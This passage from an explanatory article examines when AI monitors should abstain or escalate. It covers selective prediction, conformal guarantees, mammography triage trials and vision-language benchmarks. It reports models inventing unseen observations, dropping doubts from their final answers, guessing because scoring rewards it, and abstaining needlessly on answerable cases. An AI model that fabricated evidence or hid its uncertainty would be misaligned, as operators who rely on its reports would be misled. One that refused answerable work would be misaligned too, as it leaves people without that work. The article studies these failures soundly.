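3. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, count the answers it would release and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
5. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound stays below the target.

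If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable. The engineers then know they need a better model or sensor before they promise anything.

The bound determines how much data the plant needs. With a single threshold, a target error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound requires 299 released answers without an error. Trying ten thresholds gives ten chances to pass by luck, so the procedure allows each threshold a tenth of the 5% chance of failure, which raises the requirement to 528. Hoeffding's simpler bound would raise it to about 26,500. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction for multiple thresholds, but their pseudocode tries every observed score as a threshold and omits the correction, so an engineer who copied it would not get the theorem's guarantee.

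The guarantee's 95% refers only to chance in which calibration cases were drawn, and its 1% is an average over all released answers, so the error rate on one kind of plume can be much higher. The proof also assumes that calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution and that nobody changes the model in between. Dong and Shinnou tested the method on question answering, where separate questions are a reasonable approximation to independent cases. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one plume are closer to one case than to 300, so a plant that counted them separately would be far too sure of its threshold.

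### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction uses held-out data in a similar way, but returns a set of labels instead of releasing or withholding one. In the common version, engineers look up the probability the model gave to the true label of each held-out case. Suppose they have 99 labelled plumes and want the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. They sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the ninetieth, which might be 20%. For a new plume, the set includes every label to which the model gives at least 20%. If the model gives 85% to steam and 15% to gas, the set is {steam}. If it gives 70% to steam and 30% to gas, the set is {steam, gas}, which is a natural reason to escalate.

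(Conformal papers use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the true label, which is a different quantity from the share of cases a model answers itself.)

The guarantee applies to all the sets together, but the plant would act only on those with a single label. Suppose half of all plumes get both labels. Those sets always contain the correct label, so the permitted 10% of failures can all fall on the other half, where one verdict in five would be wrong. Dong and Shinnou's procedure directly controls the error rate among released answers, because many question-answering systems have to give a single answer or abstain.

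*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for vehicle perception that combines a set of labels with abstention. A conformal threshold decides which labels enter the set, and a second threshold decides whether to abstain. The second threshold is chosen to maximize the share of unreliable predictions withheld minus the share of reliable ones withheld. This ignores both the base rate and the costs of errors, so there is no reason to expect the threshold to suit a plant where a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm.

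The tests used standard collections of photographs and three-dimensional shapes, with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. The shapes stood in for data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and none of the photographs were taken from a car on a road. The system abstained more as conditions got worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, heavier blur raised the abstention rate from 27% to 58%. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, the system abstained on about half the pictures to begin with. The abstract gives a range from 13.5% to 63.4%, but the low figure comes from the lidar test and the high one from ImageNet, so no single system's rate rose that much.

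### Choosing who answers

A selector's decision depends only on the model, so it withholds a doubtful verdict whether or not the person who receives the case is likely to do better. The limits worked out for the fallible reviewer have the same weakness, because they assume the same pair of error rates for every plume.

Learning to defer drops that assumption. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. It scores each available expert on each case by adding the loss from that expert's answer to a fee for consulting them. A router, trained on cases with known answers, sends each new case to the expert with the lowest expected score. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two plumes. An operator familiar with the valve misjudges about 2% of plumes like the first, seen in daylight,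 but about 15% of plumes like the second, a smudge on a night camera. A selector would treat the two plumes alike. If the fee is small, a router would send the first to the operator and either leave the second to the model or send it to someone else. If the operator were equally reliable on every case, the router's rule would reduce to Chow's, with a fixed penalty for each rejection.

In the new part of the paper, the router also chooses what information the expert receives. A source is worth fetching exactly when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than the penalty for fetching it. Fetching a source can change which expert should answer. Suppose an outside specialist is wrong 8% of the time and the control-room operator 10%, but the pressure log lowers the specialist's error rate to 7% and the operator's to 3%. If the penalty for fetching the log is small, the case should go to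 the operator with the log attached.

Montreuil and colleagues also found that a natural-looking training objective can lead such a router to choose the wrong expert. The objective multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing extra information. In one of their examples, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without the information, but the router learns to choose the second because the first expert's 0.90 penalty still counts against it, even though nobody would use that option.

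For a plant, collecting the data is probably the harder problem. The router has to learn where each person goes wrong, which requires their answers on cases with known outcomes, and hardly any of those cases will be leaks. The framework also treats each expert as fixed, but an operator performs differently in the eleventh hour of a shift than in the first. Montreuil and colleagues tested it on text retrieval and on acquiring extra data features, so their results are not evidence about sensor monitoring.

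### Guarantees for rare dangers

A program that labels every plume as steam satisfies nearly all of the guarantees described so far. If one plume in 10,000 is a leak, the program is wrong 0.01% of the time. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states the general rule that always predicting the common class gives an accuracy of one minus the base rate.

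| Measure | A program that always answers "steam" |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0.01% |
| Error rate among plumes it calls steam | 0.01% |
| Share of leaks it misses | 100% |

Dong and Shinnou's procedure would certify this program. If the calibration set had 10,000 plumes, one of them a leak, the upper bound on the program's error rate would be about 0.05%, far below a 1% target. The procedure picks the loosest threshold that qualifies, so the program would never escalate a case. A conformal set that always contained only "steam" would include the correct label 99.99% of the time.

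Setting a separate guarantee for each label the model gives doesn't help either, as the third row of the table shows. Although only the model's label is available when the system runs, engineers know the true cause of each calibration case. They can therefore take the real leaks among those cases and cap the share that the system would dismiss as steam without escalating. This applies the Neyman-Pearson cap on misses to the verdicts the system gives on its own. The tradeoff is that the system will escalate or shut down for some share of harmless plumes, and the plant should report that share alongside the cap.

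To show with 95% confidence that the system dismisses no more than 5% of leaks, engineers need to test it on 59 recorded leaks with no misses. A 1% cap requires 299 leaks, and at the base rate, collecting that many means waiting for about three million plumes. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) describes the same obstacle in terms of the target miss rate, which must be at least one divided by the number of dangerous examples for the usual methods to work. The paper uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to set thresholds beyond that limit. These thresholds are extrapolations because they depend on a model of how the hardest leaks behave, and I expect a regulator would want them labelled that way.

 

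Engineers could also collect data on leaks from other plants, or stage gas releases on a test site. Both would provide more calibration cases, but the proofs assume that these cases resemble future ones, and a leak staged on a dry afternoon may look nothing like a real one on a cold, wet night.

### When the setting changes

Conditions can change in how often leaks happen or in what they look like. If corrosion raises the base rate from one leak in 10,000 plumes to one in 100, the error rate of the program that always answers "steam" rises from 0.01% to 1%, even though the program is unchanged. A guaranteed cap on the share of leaks missed still holds after this change, but not after a change in appearance caused by fog, a dirty lens or a different gas in the line.

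In Kumar and colleagues' tests on blurred photographs, the sets of labels were supposed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. On CIFAR-100, they did so 92.3% of the time with light motion blur and 77.2% with heavy blur. The model and the labels stayed the same, so the heavier blur is the likely cause of the drop.

A street-scene study from Lisbon is more ambitious and harder to interpret. In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) used bicycle-mounted cameras to collect 171,098 labelled images from several districts of the city. They trained three models to mark each pixel as path, obstacle or background. For each label, they set uncertainty thresholds on held-out images, with a target error rate as low as 1% among accepted pixels. They then ran the same method on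 COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, with people, cars and buses as the labels of interest.

On COCO, with the 1% target, 7% to 9% of the accepted "person" pixels and 13% to 17% of the accepted "car" pixels were wrong, depending on the model. The models made these errors even though they rejected at least 70% of the "person" pixels and 96% of the "car" pixels. Background pixels, which are easy and plentiful, came close to the target, with 1.1% to 1.5% wrong. This isn't a clean test of moving a system to a new place, because COCO had different labels and its own thresholds. If anything, the result is more worrying because setting new thresholds did not restore the guarantee.

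The results from Lisbon itself look worse still. One model, DINOv2, had an overall pixel accuracy of 97% and met the 1% target for path and background, but 37% of its accepted obstacle pixels were wrong. However, another figure in the same paper implies that only 16% of the model's obstacle pixels were wrong before any filtering. The thresholds rejected a third of them, which could raise the share to at most 24%, if every rejected pixel had been right. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else, so the 37% is a poor guide to how badly such a guarantee can fail. Badjie and colleagues advise checking the error rate separately for each class and each setting, and recalibrating when either changes. This advice doesn't depend on the 37% figure.

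### Machine triage in breast screening

Breast screening resembles the plant in that cancers are rare among the women screened and missing one can do serious harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of Sweden's MASAI trial, which tested machine triage of mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk on a ten-point scale. Two radiologists read those with the top score, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

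The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard, with a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. But the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%, so the trial did not establish a reduction. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of more than 100,000 women could not measure their rate precisely.

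The other results favour the AI group more clearly. Lund University reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Those percentages and the number of interval cancers imply that screening caught about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity therefore overstates how many misses the AI prevented within the two years.

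MASAI routed mammograms by risk, and a radiologist read every one, so the AI's coverage was zero. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed routing by uncertainty, with software deciding the cases on which it was certain and referring the others to a radiologist. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a version of this on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Their software estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When it was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

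The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38% of the examinations alone, and the detection rate was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading. Cancer was about as common among the examinations on which the software was certain (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6), so the software's uncertainty did not track cancer risk. The study used past examinations, so it did not show how radiologists would read if they saw only the hard cases.

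Low-risk cases can also go without any human reader. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study from March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much.

Neither kind of routing identifies the range of gas probabilities in which the plant should escalate. At the costs used earlier, a plume with a 1% chance of gas should go to a reviewer, but both kinds of routing would put it at the back of the queue or leave it to the machine because its risk and uncertainty are low. A plume with a 50% chance of gas is as uncertain as possible, so routing by uncertainty would put it at the front of the reviewer's queue, even though the reviewer's error rate makes an immediate shutdown cheaper.

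## Whether models know when the evidence is insufficient

The rules so far all rely on a number from the model, usually the probability of a leak or the model's confidence in its own verdict. That number can be wrong in two ways.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the plumes to which it gives a 10% chance of being gas, about one in ten should turn out to be gas. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

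ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model gives 80 verdicts at 90% confidence and 72 are right, its accuracy matches its confidence, so that group adds nothing to the calibration error. If it gives another 20 at 60% confidence and 8 are right, its accuracy on those is 40%, which is 20 points below its confidence. That group is a fifth of the cases, so the overall calibration error is 4 points.

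A program that gives every plume the base rate, a 0.01% chance of being gas, has zero calibration error but is useless for choosing which plumes to escalate. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random leak scores higher than a random harmless plume, with ties counting as half. This program scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Engineers with enough labelled cases can map the old scores to new ones, as Elkan's correction for the base rate does. But a mapping that keeps the scores in order doesn't change the ranking.

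Even a calibrated, confident verdict can rest on insufficient evidence. Given an image that steam and gas produce equally often, a well-calibrated model would still be 99.99% confident that the plume is steam, from the base rate alone. Noticing that the picture doesn't settle the question is a different skill. It takes two rates to measure:

- how often the model abstains when the evidence is insufficient, which should be high
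- how often it abstains when the evidence is sufficient, which should be low

Abstention is calibrated, in this looser sense, when a model usually abstains on cases with insufficient evidence and rarely abstains on cases with sufficient evidence. A model can meet the first condition by always abstaining, or the second by never abstaining, so both rates are needed. If a model abstains on 40% of cases of each kind, its abstention rate doesn't depend on whether the evidence is sufficient.

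### Videos with the answer removed

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), a benchmark that Meta released in August, measured both rates for sixteen vision-language models. It has 1,404 matched pairs made with a physics simulator. One half of each pair contains everything needed to answer a question, and a single change makes the other half unanswerable. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome. In 500, the video stops before a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling down steps, has finished. The other 702 keep the same video but change the question to one that the video can't answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

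The benchmark's score combines the two abstention rates with accuracy on the answerable half:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable cases − abstention on answerable cases)

A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.292, with the standard prompt, which didn't mention abstention. It answered 63% of the answerable cases correctly and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones and 1.5% of the answerable ones. (Those averages multiply to about 0.30. The published figure is slightly lower because it is the average of separate scores for four sets of pairs.) When the prompt asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, still without mentioning abstention, Gemini's score rose to 0.328.

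They also tried adding to the standard prompt an instruction not to guess when the evidence was insufficient and to respond "I don't know". These are some of the results, as of August 2026, with the instruction's effect after each arrow:

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
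| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

The best score with the instruction was 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning budget. Adding one sentence made a very large difference, which suggests that poor vision alone does not explain the low scores without it. The original prompt also pushed the model to answer. It said that the output would guide a robot in real time, and told the model to analyse the scene briefly and "then provide your final answer", so a model that answered was partly just following instructions. Anyone writing a prompt for a plant monitor should account for this effect of wording, and should also check the middle column, since the same sentence made Gemma abstain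 on a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Small rates in that column matter more at a plant than in the score, which weights the two abstention rates equally. If one plume in 100 is truly ambiguous, then out of 10,000 plumes, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved rates would abstain on 83 of the 100 ambiguous ones and about 416 of the 9,900 clear ones, so about five in six of its abstentions would be needless.

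The score can also penalize a model for honestly abstaining, because it counts any abstention as an error when the video contains the answer. In an earlier run of the benchmark, when the video showed the colour on top of a die, models named it correctly only 25.5% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing among six colours. They abstained on 1.8% of those videos. A model that can't read the dice ought to abstain more often.

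When models failed to abstain, they usually invented an observation, which happened in 87% to 99% of roughly 100 such failures from each of six models. In one scene, a wall hid the moving object, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounding. If a probability is based on an invented observation, comparing it with the escalation range is useless, however carefully someone has computed the range's limits.

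**Missing evidence is harder to notice than an impossible question.** Pramono and colleagues report that models abstained about four times as often on the impossible questions as on the videos with missing evidence, taking the median across models. Both figures come from an earlier run. The team later found duplicated clips and wrong answers in the hidden-outcome set, repaired or dropped 46 of its 226 pairs, and reran most of the tests, but not the impossible questions about chaotic scenes. Combining the new results with the old ones for those questions gives a median ratio of about three. This comparison is imperfect because the models behind the public interfaces may have changed between runs, but all sixteen models still abstained more often on the impossible questions.

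Models also seem more likely to abstain when the gap in the evidence is visible. In the earlier run, they abstained on average 41% of the time when two balls raced through a tunnel and the exit was out of sight, but never when asked whether a block would slide off a surface. The plume is more like the sliding block, because nothing in the picture looks missing.

### Photographs and road scenes

Simulated videos are very different from a real plant, but tests on real photographs gave a similar result. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, September 2026) tested eleven models on 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. He and Chen first removed questions whose wording gave away the answer, a serious problem in older collections. In one older collection, a simple classifier given only the text could identify the unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy.

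When the models simply received a question, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and three closed models on 16.3%. When the researchers instead asked whether the photograph could answer the question, the models correctly said no 78.0% and 94.9% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the models knew all along. But asked this way, the closed models also rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions, up from 2.0%, and the open models rejected 22.8%, up from none. The gap between the two abstention rates did widen a great deal, from 14 to 63 points for the closed models, so the question draws out real discrimination along with a lot of excess caution. (The labels aren't perfect either. A manual check of 100 test questions found 93% of them correct.)

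*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each question about a recorded street scene with the same question after removing camera views or moments needed to answer it. In November 2026, five open models still answered 30% to 71% of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence, and abstained on 7% to 17% of those that had it. Gemma-4-12B had the lowest rate of both errors.

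The questions about motion are the most relevant to a plume. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of them correctly when it had the frames it needed, but it both answered correctly with those frames and abstained without them on only 1%. It could locate all the relevant evidence for about half of these questions, so finding the right vehicle evidently didn't help it abstain when the frames didn't show whether the vehicle was moving.

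None of these studies tested the frontier models of autumn 2026, whose rates may be much better. The Meta benchmark offers weak evidence of a trend because it includes two generations of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro without the instruction (0.199 against 0.224) but clearly above it with the instruction (0.564 against 0.448). Newer models may be getting better at abstaining when told they can, without abstaining more often on their own.

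### What a probe can show

Pramono and colleagues think that models register the missing evidence internally but fail to express it. Similarly, for text, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable, but often don't abstain when it isn't.

Some of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes a video and a question. Here, the probes predict whether the question is answerable. The researchers trained them on one set of pairs and tested them on another, for example training on hidden outcomes and testing on impossible questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC for these transfers ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. It stayed nearly as high when the researchers kept only the unanswerable cases where the model had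 given a definite answer, so the probes weren't just detecting that the model was about to abstain.

They also tried steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model runs. As the steering direction, they used the average hidden state for unanswerable cases minus the average for answerable ones. With the "I don't know" instruction, adding this direction at one layer of Qwen raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it on unanswerable videos cut abstention from 67% to 32%. Without the instruction, adding it did almost nothing in Qwen, although it worked in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B under either prompt.

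A successful probe shows that a classifier can predict the label from the model's hidden states, but the information it uses may be about something else that goes with the label rather than whether the evidence is sufficient. Probes trained and tested on the same set of pairs scored a perfect 1.0 from the first layer, which the researchers rightly discount because a video with a wall across it looks different from one without. Testing across sets removes the most obvious shortcuts but not all of them, because every set came from the same simulator and the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each transfer.

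A harder test is to change the dataset. He and Chen found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 on their own photographs fell to 0.57 and 0.56 on two other collections, barely better than chance. Their own trained method, which also reads the hidden states, fell from 0.93 to between 0.57 and 0.58. These results show that the probe had not found a general signal for insufficient evidence. They don't prove that the models lacked the information, because the other collections contain different kinds of unanswerable question, and some have flaws.

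Steering addresses a different objection, that the information might be present in the model without affecting its behaviour, because changing the direction changes what the model does. But steering the model to say "I don't know" about videos it can answer would also be expected to work if the direction controlled hedging in general. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue against it, citing the transfers between sets. Those transfers were uneven. Directions from hidden outcomes and their impossible questions raised abstention in other sets to 75% on average, while with directions from the chaotic sets abstention reached only 15%. The hidden-outcome and chaotic-video directions were almost perpendicular, which suggests at least two signals. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers a different model, also reports results that vary between tests.

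Some models carry usable information about some kinds of missing evidence, but their answers often don't reflect it. Saying that a model "knows" a plume is ambiguous would require a probe that works on plumes, including plumes filmed with cameras and in weather that weren't in its training data. With such a probe, engineers could use its output directly as an escalation signal, whatever the model wrote. They would need access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

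### Reasoning first

Models trained to reason step by step can be less likely to admit that they can't tell. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in text, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and mathematics problems with the key facts deleted. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics, for which developers had specifically trained them.

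The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. In other cases, the model invented the missing fact and used it to solve the problem. Letting the model s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention got worse or stayed the same. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and even among these, the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The August 2026 results on video are mixed as well. These are the shares of unanswerable cases on which each model abstained, without the added instruction:

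| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% (off) | 49% (on) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% (low) | 30% (default) |
| GPT-5 | 12% (off) | 10% (high) |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 38% (Instruct) | 29% (Thinking) |

In 24% of the failures by the thinking version of Qwen, the reasoning included doubts that the answer left out. With the instruction, the order reversed, and the thinking version abstained on 74% of the unanswerable cases, compared with 66% for the other version. It also abstained needlessly about twice as often. This fits DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's earlier finding that a smaller Qwen model benefited from reasoning only when the prompt also gave it a reason to be careful.

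Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite, correct answers. If so, the effect of reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model, and a plant can't assume that turning reasoning on makes a monitor more cautious. The plant has to measure both rates with the reasoning setting it will use.

### Confident mistakes

A plant could ignore what the model says about its evidence and instead filter answers by the probabilities the model assigns to its words. But after pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, and this post-training changes those probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues measured the change on 22,267 trivia questions in *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026). Their clearest comparison follows one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through successive training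 stages, with answers of about the same length at each. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
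| After rewards for checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Post-training made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. A filter with a 95% confidence threshold would release about four times as many answers as before, and the share of wrong answers among them would be more than three times as large.

Some of that rise comes from releasing more answers, and a stricter cut-off might undo that part. Recalibration could also lower the stated confidence. Neither would help much if the ranking had got worse, as Huang and colleagues report it had. They asked the models the same question several times and measured how much the answers disagreed, since disagreement is often a sign of guessing. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the pretrained models and 0.51 after post-training. In about two thirds of the confident errors, the model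 repeated the same wrong answer when asked again.

They also compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. The upper figure is doubtful because it comes from Qwen3-8B, whose confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table but from 92 to 924 in another. Still, confident errors increased in every model family, and much of the increase remained in the three models they retested without the chat formatting.

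Five methods for catching these errors at the time of answering did poorly on a Llama model. The best removed 8.3% of the errors while keeping 97% of the right answers. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% and lost a third of the right answers, a much worse trade-off than a similar instruction achieved on video. This may be because a model can notice when a wall in a video hides the outcome, while a false memory leaves no visible gap in the evidence.

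These rates come from text questions and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't carry over to a plant monitor. The same kind of error also occurs with images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three vision-language models gave the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, and their answers didn't change when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture. The six cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are, but no usable confidence threshold would have stopped these six.

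A filter that is fairly good at ranking true claims above false ones can still leave people with most of the work. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tests such a filter on 1,440 claims that an object is present in an image, half of them true. The filter scores each claim by how much the model's support for it depends on the image, and its AUROC is 0.84. It could release only 18% of the claims if no more than 5% of those released could be false, and 40% if the limit was 20%. The researchers set the cut-off on the same data they used to calculate these figures, so a plant that needed to guarantee the 5% limit would have to send more than 82% of such cases to people.

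## Training models to escalate instead of guessing

Unlike a filter, which can only release or hold back a model's answers, training can change the answers themselves, so it first needs an example of a good one. For the plume, a useful escalation might read: "There is white vapour beside valve 12. I can't tell from the picture whether it's steam or gas, and the gas sensor on this line is offline. Work can continue if it's steam, but the line needs to be shut off now if it's gas. The pressure log would help. It's probably steam, with about a 1% chance of gas."

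The message names the missing evidence, explains what each reading would mean for the plant, and passes the question to someone who can investigate. Naming the evidence tells the operator what to check. It also gives a trainer something to grade, since a model that reports a working sensor as offline has made a false statement. Reddy and colleagues similarly argue that when a refusal states what the picture lacks, people can audit it or resolve it by supplying a better picture.

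The big developers' published guidance calls only in general terms for models to escalate instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells models to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" and lists "expressing uncertainty" as a way to limit harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "Calibrated" among the parts of honesty the constitution covers.

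Both documents concern general assistants, so a plant would have to add its own rules about when to escalate and to whom. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to "default to inaction" when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. That is usually safe for a chatbot, but it would be bad advice for a plant monitor, because inaction means letting work continue near a possible leak.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

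Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and admitting doubt earns zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers pay attention to these tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on several.

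The repair is to charge for wrong answers. If the model should answer only when it is at least t sure, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Here is what the rule does to a model with an 80% chance of being right:

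| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |
| 99% | 99 | −19.0 |

At 75% it should answer, and at 90% it should say "I don't know".

A plant can get the penalties from its own costs. With the perfect reviewer, correctly carrying on saves the 1 that a review would have cost, and wrongly carrying on loses 999 more than a review would have. A penalty of 999 corresponds to t = 99.9%, which is how sure the monitor had to be before calling the plume steam. With the fallible reviewer, escalating costs 3.5 on average if the plume is steam and 101 if it is gas. Measured from there, the points are:

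| Choice | Plume is steam | Plume is gas |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +3.5 | −899 |
| Shut down | −46.5 | +101 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0 |

A model that maximised these points would escalate whenever the chance of gas was between about 0.4% and 32%, the same range as before.

Penalties for wrong answers change what models learn. In an early experiment described in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three small and medium-sized models on trivia, once with ordinary scoring and once with penalties. They then graded all the models with penalties on two sets of questions. The models trained with penalties scored higher in all six comparisons, but only one of their six scores was above zero, the score a model would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

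### Rewarding honest confidence

The penalty rule builds one threshold into training. Another approach trains the model to report its confidence, so the threshold can be set after training. The methods below all use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

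Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It works like this:

1. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence s between 0 and 1.
2. A grader marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The reward is the mark minus (s − mark)², a penalty known as the Brier score.

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%, so honest reporting scores best on average. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected score of p², so its score also rises as it gets better at the task.

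A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, can reward a model for giving an answer it knows is wrong. An honest model with a 20% chance of being right would expect a score of about −0.30, but it could score zero by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, an honest model's expected score is p², where p is its chance of being right. This is never below zero, so the model gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

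RLCR trains calibration, and a calibrated model may still rank its answers badly. Luo and colleagues therefore reward the ranking directly, in a method called Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). The training loop has four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of questions many times, stating a confidence each time. The main experiments used 48 questions and 32 answers to each.
2. The software pools all 1,536 answers and sorts them from least to most confident.
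3. Each answer gets a weight that rises with its rank. In a pool of N answers, the least confident gets 1/N, the next gets 1/N + 1/(N − 1), and so on.
4. A right answer earns its weight and a wrong one loses it.

In a pool of six, the weights are 0.17, 0.37, 0.62, 0.95, 1.45 and 2.45, so an error at the highest confidence rank is penalised about fifteen times as heavily as one at the lowest. The weights are adapted from the area under the risk-coverage curve. The original measure only penalises errors, so a model would gain nothing from being confident when it is right.

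Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on questions needing several steps of reasoning, some with misleading or incomplete evidence:

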